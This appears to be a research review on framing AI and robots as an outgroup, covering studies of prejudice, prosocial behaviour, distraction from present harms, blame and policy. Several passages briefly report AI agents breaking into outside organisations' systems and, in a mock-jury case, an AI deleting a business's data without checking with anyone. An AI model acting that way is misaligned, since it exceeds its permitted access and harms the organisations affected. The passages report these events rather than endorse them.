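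Jackson and colleagues also found a pattern that favours the other theory. In data covering 37 countries and 42 years, explicit prejudice increased more where automation advanced fastest, and rising unemployment partly explained the link. They suggest that robots unite people who see them as a distinct social group, whereas self-checkout tills and other machines without an identity just make people compete for work. If so, outgroup framing might reduce prejudice by making machines seem more like a group, but they didn't test this.

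### Threats from robots

Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that people who feel threatened by robots become less helpful to other people. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, published in the Chinese journal *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, reports three surveys followed by five experiments.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
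|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 27,901 Europeans | Perceived robot threat and their country's score for giving, volunteering and helping strangers | More threat went with lower scores (correlation −0.13) |
| 1b | 26,751 Europeans | Perceived robot threat and support for humanitarian aid | More threat went with less support (−0.15) |
| 2 | 148 people in China | Perceived robot threat and willingness to help others | More threat went with less willingness (−0.41) |
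| 3 | 270 people | Videos of capable robots or clumsy ones | Willingness to help was 5.20 out of 7 after capable robots, 5.44 after clumsy ones |
| 4 | 270 people | Writing about threats from robots or about robots assisting humans | 4.86 after threats, 5.11 after assistance |
| 5 | 400 people | Articles saying robots would or wouldn't take jobs, with an ingroup or outgroup member to help | For an outgroup member, 3.76 after the threatening article and 4.26 after the other; no clear change for an ingroup member |
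| 6 | 270 people | The same two articles | 5.60 after the threatening article, 5.79 after the other |
| 7 | 161 students | The writing tasks from Study 4 | Letters to poor children averaged 72 characters after threats, 121 after assistance |

The surveys add little evidence. Study 1a gave everyone in a country the same generosity score, so it can't show whether the people who feared robots were less generous. In Study 1b, one of the four questions about humanitarian aid measured how much people knew about it, not how kind they were.

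The experiments are more informative. In Study 5, people wrote down the initials of someone from a group they belonged to, or from a group they didn't. They then rated how important it was to help that person and make them happy. The threatening article reduced willingness to help only towards the outgroup member, which fits realistic group conflict theory. But many people asked about their own group may have thought of a close friend or relative. Their willingness to help averaged 5.80 out of 7 and might have stayed high whatever they read.

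Study 6 tested whether the effect depends on how people compare themselves morally with others. Threat seemed to reduce helpfulness mainly among people who were more interested in stories about cheats and liars than in stories about volunteers. The difference in effect between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level, so it may be due to chance.

Study 7 asked students to write an encouraging letter to children in remote, poor areas and used the letter's length as its measure of behaviour. The lengths varied so much that a few long letters could have produced much of the difference, and a short letter can also be kind.

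Xu and colleagues think threat makes people less helpful by causing collective angst, worry about the future of one's group, in this case humanity. In Studies 2 to 4, people who felt more threatened reported more of this worry, and people who worried more were less helpful. Common human identity, measured in Study 4, did not explain the effect. Worry about losing one's own job partly explained it, but not after the researchers accounted for collective angst.

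Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why worrying about humanity would make people less helpful to other humans. They argue that a common danger unites people only if they think there are enough resources to deal with it and that everyone will suffer equally. Robots may replace less skilled workers first, so neither condition holds. They also suggest that people don't think robots have enough of a mind to be a proper enemy, and look for human scapegoats instead.

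In another study, Yu and his colleagues examined how people respond when robots threaten their sense of control. Some look for order in unequal social structures, according to PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity*. A threat from machines could therefore make people more willing to accept hierarchy among humans.

None of the five experiments on helpfulness had a neutral comparison. The people who seemed more helpful had seen clumsy robots, written about useful ones or read that their jobs were safe. Threat may have made one group less helpful, or reassurance may have made the other more helpful. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In a field experiment by a different team (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who had received help from a robot were more helpful to other people.

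The main differences in the experiments were also small (d of roughly 0.3), and most were only just significant. If an effect of this size is real, studies with these sample sizes should sometimes miss it and sometimes find stronger evidence for it. A large replication would therefore be more convincing than another study of 270 people.

### Whether the results conflict

The American and Chinese papers partly measured different things. A person can accept an immigrant as a doctor and still not stop to give a stranger directions. The American studies were also about specific minorities, while most of the Chinese measures of helpfulness were about people in general. Someone could become less prejudiced by treating all strangers equally coldly.

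Another explanation, suggested by Xu and colleagues, is that the American studies made people think about robots, while their own made people feel threatened by them. Study 4 in each paper fits this explanation. In the American study, robots were fellow members of a community, while in the Chinese study, people had to imagine robots causing unemployment and danger and challenging human nature.

This explanation is less certain for the two most similar studies. Xu and colleagues wrote their own articles for Study 5, partly modelled on those from Study 2 in the American paper, and both studies included an article about robots taking human jobs. Americans who read their version were more accepting of outgroups than the comparison group, but people in China who read theirs were less willing to help an outgroup member. The Chinese article also called robots a real threat to humans, and its readers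 filled in a questionnaire about such threats straight afterwards, so the danger may have seemed more vivid to them. The results could also differ because of the country, the measure or chance.

An experiment could test most of these explanations by randomly assigning people in both countries to read about robots as neighbours, robots as a threat or something unrelated, and then measuring both prejudice and helpfulness. A fourth text could describe the same threat but call the machines "them" and humanity "us". Neither paper included such a text, so it is unclear whether outgroup framing would unite people, as a nonhuman group can, or divide them, as a threat can.

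### People who use AI

If the presence of a nonhuman group strengthens common human identity, people who know AI well might identify more with humanity. Wang and Peng tested this with four surveys in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (2023). The first three had between 806 and 981 Chinese participants, and the fourth had 90 people in China and 87 in the United States. Participants said how often they used various kinds of AI and how much they identified with "all humans everywhere".

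People with more hands-on experience of AI that requires some understanding of how it works identified more with humanity, with a correlation of 0.30 in the first survey. A repeat survey six months later again found that these experienced users tended to see AI as more humanlike and closer to human ability. People who saw AI this way also identified more strongly with humanity. Using beginner-friendly products did not have the same link.

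In the third survey, the link with experience remained after controlling for education, age, travel abroad and several other differences. People who expected AI to replace almost all jobs also identified more with humanity. This supports the optimistic view of threat, although people who feel part of humanity don't necessarily help others.

In the Chinese surveys, the researchers subtracted people's identification with their fellow Chinese from their identification with humanity. Experienced users could therefore have scored higher because they identified less with their fellow Chinese, rather than more with humanity. The fourth survey didn't use this subtraction and still found correlations of 0.36 in China and 0.71 in the United States. But without the subtraction, people who give high answers to every question would also produce a correlation.

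All four surveys were correlational, so people who already felt part of humanity may have been more drawn to AI. Wang and Peng interpret their results as a sign that experienced users see AI as an outgroup. But they asked whether AI was humanlike and how close it was to human ability, and someone can rate AI high on both while regarding it as a colleague.

### When machines make people seem less human

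The common ingroup identity model assumes that people notice how different machines are from humans. A machine that seems to have emotions could instead make the two look alike. In *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2025), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill describe one result, which they call "assimilation-induced dehumanization". People who see emotional abilities in a machine credit it with a more humanlike mind, but still regard it as less than human. Their view of other people then shifts towards their view of the machine.

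In Kim and McGill's experiments, people who had encountered emotionally capable machines saw humans as less human and were more willing to accept poor treatment of workers. For example, a customer used to a cheerful virtual assistant might start to treat a human assistant as a device for answering questions.

These machines weren't enemies, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about outgroup framing. A speaker who stresses how alien machines are might prevent this effect. But a speaker who says they hate us or want our jobs also attributes emotions and desires to them, which might encourage it.

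### Automation and immigration

Research on immigration gives the clearest reason to worry that fear of machines can turn into hostility to people. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the threat of automation makes people feel less secure and more supportive of anti-immigration policies. Xu and colleagues cite later work by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz that linked concern about automation to negative views of immigrants and discrimination against them. They also cite the political scientist Nicole Wu, who found that the threat of automation increased support for restrictions on immigration and foreign goods.

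This seems to contradict the idea that people fear either immigrants or robots but seldom both. Jackson and colleagues illustrate that idea with two presidents. As of 2019, Donald Trump had often warned about immigration but never about automation's effect on jobs, while Barack Obama had done the opposite. But politicians choose themes that suit their supporters, so their speeches are weak evidence of what a worried factory worker feels.

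People may blame immigrants partly because they don't realise that a machine took the job. If so, telling them could protect immigrants, and framing AI as an outgroup would be one way to tell them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the people in Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's research were already concerned about automation. Someone may know that robots cause unemployment and still want fewer competitors for the jobs that remain. Restricting immigration may also seem easier than stopping a technology.

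The wording of a message could make this worse. Harari's phrase "AI immigrants" relies on listeners applying their worries about immigrants to machines. The comparison may reinforce those worries in listeners who already have them and fail to convince the rest. Nobody appears to have tested whether the phrase changes attitudes to human immigrants.

### Skits and insults

Some jokes about machines are also hostile to people. In some online skits, robots called "clankers" take the place of Black people in scenes from segregated America, such as a diner refusing to serve them. Others show a parent appalled that a daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend, much like older scenes about interracial couples.

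A viewer could take such a skit as mockery of racists, or enjoy it as a way to repeat racist jokes without naming a human target. Either way, the skit reminds people of race. The unifying effect in the American studies depends on race seeming less important next to a robot, so a skit that gives the robot the role of a racial minority might not have that effect. This is an inference, since neither the American nor the Chinese studies used material like this.

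Other insults directly target people who use AI. "Slopper" mocks someone who relies on a chatbot for everything, and "cogsucker" mocks someone who seems too fond of one. These words treat the user as a kind of traitor. Groups are often harsh towards disloyal members, and Steain and colleagues found this even when the member was a robot.

Under the common ingroup identity model, people who see machines as "them" should count all humans as "us", including chatbot users. The insults suggest that some people instead group chatbot users with the machines. Researchers could test this by adding "people who rely on AI" to the groups that participants sort into boxes.

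## Does the frame draw attention to the wrong harms?

Even if a machine adversary unites people, it could unite them over the wrong problem. Some critics say that warnings about rebellious machines distract people from damage AI is already doing. Others say that such warnings blame software for what people and companies do. Campaigners for safety policy worry that anger at machines will produce rules that protect people's sense of being special without making a disaster less likely. These critics disagree about what makes a harm the wrong focus, so evidence that answers one complaint may not answer the others.

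### Distant harms and present ones

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of people signed it, including many who build AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected in Undark that "money and attention are finite". He argued that AI was already making errors, reproducing bias, displacing workers and using a lot of energy, and that fixing these problems would cost companies far more than discussing a hypothetical problem. He also thought talk of extinction was good marketing, because it made the technology sound very powerful.

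Others shared Calo's view. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords said apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

These critics assume that documented harms should come before harms that might never happen. That is reasonable if the distant harm is very unlikely, and Calo called the risk low. He saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would set different priorities, even if they cared just as much about bias. Calo's confidence is also harder to share now that AI agents have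 broken into the systems of outside organisations, although these break-ins are far less serious than extinction.

The complaint fits outgroup framing only in part, because people can describe AI as "them" while talking about present harms, as in "Them clankers taking all our jobs." The frame is more likely to draw attention away from harms that don't set humans against machines, such as biased lending, even when they are happening now.

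### Whether worry is limited

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people have limited mental and emotional resources, so becoming anxious about one threat leaves them less anxious about others. A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts that worry about one threat makes other dangers seem worse too. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both and adds a third possibility, that people in an emergency deliberately give slower dangers a lower priority.

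The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test because it brought a frightening new threat while many people were worried about the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Other studies found less worry about the climate during the pandemic, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed.

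Some of the disagreement may come from treating worry and attention as the same thing. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it any less. If AI works the same way, frightening talk about machines could take up space in the news without changing how much people worry about biased decisions.

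### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly with three online experiments between February and June 2024. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one experiment. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

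One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw five about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

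The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with seeing no headlines. A dash means the experiment didn't include the measure.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

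Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly distinguishable from chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for the number of tests, the rises of 0.12 and 0.36 were no longer significant.

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), so it should not be ignored. But the third experiment was larger and found a small rise. Weighting the two results by the number of participants gives an average drop of about 0.1 on a 10-point scale. If catastrophic headlines make present harms seem less important, the effect is probably very small.

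The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants gave existential risks about the same impact ratings as immediate ones, which is strange if they were thinking about how many people would suffer. Someone who has just read about extinction may also rate the impact of bias lower because they are now comparing it with extinction, even if they are just as willing to act on it.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people overlook current ones. The experiments support that reading and are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

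Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are weaker evidence about outgroup framing. The headlines warned of a catastrophe, but the experiments didn't vary whether machines were presented as a rival group, and people may pay attention for longer to a danger that comes from an enemy. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could express high concern about all of them. Asking them to divide a fixed amount of money or time between the risks would have been a harder test. They also answered right after reading, whereas the critics are concerned about the effect of years of news coverage.

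Calo's argument was about money and political effort as well as worry. Legislatures have limited time, so one AI bill can delay another even if voters want both. Early government action provides mixed evidence for his argument. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as safety tests for powerful models. The summit the British government held at Bletchley Park the following month concentrated on catastrophic risks. Neither shows what governments would have done without talk of extinction. But independent audits for bias and for dangerous capabilities require many of the same state powers, so the people who want each may help each other more often than they compete.

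### Blaming the machine

Critics of the frame also object that it leads people to blame the machine rather than those who designed it, sold it or put it to use. They think this directs attention to the wrong target, because an AI system can't pay compensation, change its policy or go to prison. Lawyers have an obvious reason to agree, since an AI system can't be a defendant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but says researchers still need controlled studies of how much such language matters.

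FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) makes the broadest version of this argument. The institute, an American think tank that advises charities on how to present social issues, says that people tend to see AI as opposed to humankind. It believes this habit makes it harder to notice how humans build and use AI, and how AI repeats human prejudice. It also describes a second habit, in which people assume that technology is neutral and blame any harm on a bad individual who misused it. Both habits lead people to overlook the company's role.

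The FrameWorks Institute's remedy is to define AI in mundane terms, as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". A longer version adds that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. The institute tested these definitions and many other messages on 7,867 American adults in three surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant read one short message or none, then answered questions about AI.

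Some participants read that people choose the data, design and test the system, and interpret its results. Two versions of this explanation lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with reading nothing, but only one of these changes was significant at the 5% level. Reading that AI "echoes" the interests of people in power raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%, while a version that mentioned society's biases but not power had no clear effect. This suggests that mentioning powerful people can modestly help readers see a human cause.

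The surveys also asked about policies, including independent audits, a right to sue AI companies and a halt to AI until someone had assessed its ethical impact. But the results the institute published to support its advice are only about understanding, so they don't show that people who think of AI as a computer process want stricter rules for the companies that make it. Most of the fieldwork also took place before people had much experience of ChatGPT, and all of it long before AI agents were widely used.

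The institute's interviews and focus groups raise a more serious problem. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that humans control. The institute counts this as a success because it wants to move people away from "unrealized dystopian concerns".

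For anyone who takes loss of control seriously, defining AI as a data process is a failure. It corrects the mistaken belief that AI is a hostile being by encouraging another, that humans must therefore be in control. An AI system can pursue a goal its makers didn't intend without being conscious, just as a virus can spread without awareness. The institute itself notes a different drawback, that the definition may strengthen the idea that AI is objective.

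Events in 2026 gave people reason to worry about both AI systems and the people who use them. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems, and in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI tools. The Quinnipiac poll found that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI itself. An accurate message about one danger could still leave out the other.

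### Whether humanlike descriptions let companies off

If the frame shifts blame from companies to machines, it probably does so by making machines seem to have minds. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) examined this with 180 people. Each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

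People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. Each extra point on a 7-point scale of perceived mind was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 points less for the company. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less. The result was only a correlation, but Joo followed it with two experiments, one of which described the AI to some readers as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. The experiments confirmed that perceiving a mind in AI increases the blame people put on it.

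People can blame an AI more without blaming its makers less. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found that describing an AI in humanlike terms made people hold the artist who used it less responsible but the technologist behind it more responsible. This makes sense if people think of the technologist as something like a parent or an employer. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people still held developers responsible even when they thought the AI had played the main part. Adding a developer to the story reduced how much they blamed the human user and left their view of the AI largely unchanged.

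In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the evidence favoured humanlike wording having no effect on how people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for a harm. The harms included a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The articles about catastrophic risks also barely changed the rankings of users and developers, though the result for the AI was inconclusive.

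So an article that says a model "thinks" probably does little to protect the company that made it. None of these studies tested an outgroup message, which goes further by presenting the machine as an opponent with its own side. The stories about Tay come closest because they make the AI a character, but they describe it as a hiker with a dog, not as an enemy.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

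Blaming a machine could still matter in court, where somebody else has to pay. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. One case involved a kidnapping faked with a cloned voice, and another involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

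About 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The table shows three jurors whose answers about a leaked manuscript started out identical and ended up very different.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A after the AI was out | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
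| Juror B after the AI was out | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C after the AI was out | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, so the company took on only about half of the AI's fault. Juror C gave the company less fault than before and more than doubled the victim's share, which in many American states would reduce the victim's compensation.

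In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on part of the AI's share, as with jurors B and C. That figure assumes that the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer usually does for an employee. If it's acceptable to scale up everyone's share in proportion, as American law often does when one party can't pay, the figure falls to 27%. Some of the remaining changes may also be noise, since people who divide up fault twice won't always answer consistently, and no comparison group did the task twice with the AI still included.

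This is the best evidence that blaming a machine can hurt somebody other than its maker. But it doesn't explain much about why jurors blamed the AI. Those who thought that everyday AI systems could plan or feel were only slightly more likely to blame it, with correlations of about 0.1 that could easily be due to chance. Some jurors blamed the AI for a more practical reason, such as that it had deleted files without checking with anyone. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't vary how the cases described the AI. To test the frame, researchers could give half the jurors a version that uses the phrases "the AIs" and "our files", then see whether those jurors assign more of the fault to the victim.

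### Rules that protect people's place

Campaigners for safety policy could win the argument about blame and still be disappointed with the laws that follow. They would see a harm as the wrong one to focus on if remedying it didn't change the chance of a catastrophe. Other people who fear AI, such as an illustrator, a priest or a trade unionist, may want laws that keep humans in certain roles, whether or not those laws make anyone safer.

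One such law would create a right to a human, letting people insist that a person make or review an important decision. Americans seem very receptive to the principle. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason, because 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. The German respondents seem to have felt similarly, since they found AI far more threatening when it decided on a treatment than when it recommended one.

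Safety rules are also popular, with 86% support for independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll. The two surveys asked questions too different for a close comparison of the percentages, but the results don't suggest that people who want a human in charge are less interested in testing. As with the headlines about catastrophe, people can support both human control and testing because they haven't had to choose between them.

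The two kinds of rule also overlap. A judge who reviews a program's advice on parole may catch an error, which improves safety as well as protecting dignity. But a right to a human applies when somebody is waiting for a decision. It wouldn't reveal a model's capabilities before release or stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer system while carrying out an ordinary task. Even if Senator Gallego's call-centre bill worked as intended and every caller who asked for a person got one, the most powerful AI systems would be no safer.

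Whether outgroup framing pushes people towards such rules may depend on the threat a speaker chooses. "They are spoiling our culture" leads naturally to labels on machine-made songs or a ban on AI in certain jobs, while "They will slip out of our control" leads more naturally to an off switch. Both cast machines as "them", so the symbolic threat to culture, rather than the frame itself, may turn attention away from safety. This is a guess based on the finding that messages work best when the remedy matches the danger, and nobody appears to have tested it.

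A related trial by Wang will test whether reflecting on their economic or cultural identity changes which consequences of AI people want addressed. Participants will first say what consequences they expect from AI, and some will then reflect on their identity. Afterwards, everyone will divide $100 between four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences, and will rate policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

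Dividing a fixed sum tests priorities better than separate ratings do. If people who have thought about their culture give more to one organisation, they must give less to the others, even if they worry about all four problems as much as before. This is closer to the choice a legislature or charitable foundation faces.

With 600 to 800 participants, the trial can detect differences between the groups as small as about d = 0.24 to 0.28. It can detect whether the reflection affects some kinds of people more than others only if the difference is at least about d = 0.5. Wang scheduled the trial to end on 1 November 2026 and has posted no results.

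Even a clear result would answer only part of the question, because participants reflect on human groups, such as an economic class, rather than on humanity as opposed to machines. Also, none of the four policy areas covers the testing or control of advanced AI, although national security comes close. A follow-up could add an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and have some participants read about machines as a rival group before they divide the money.
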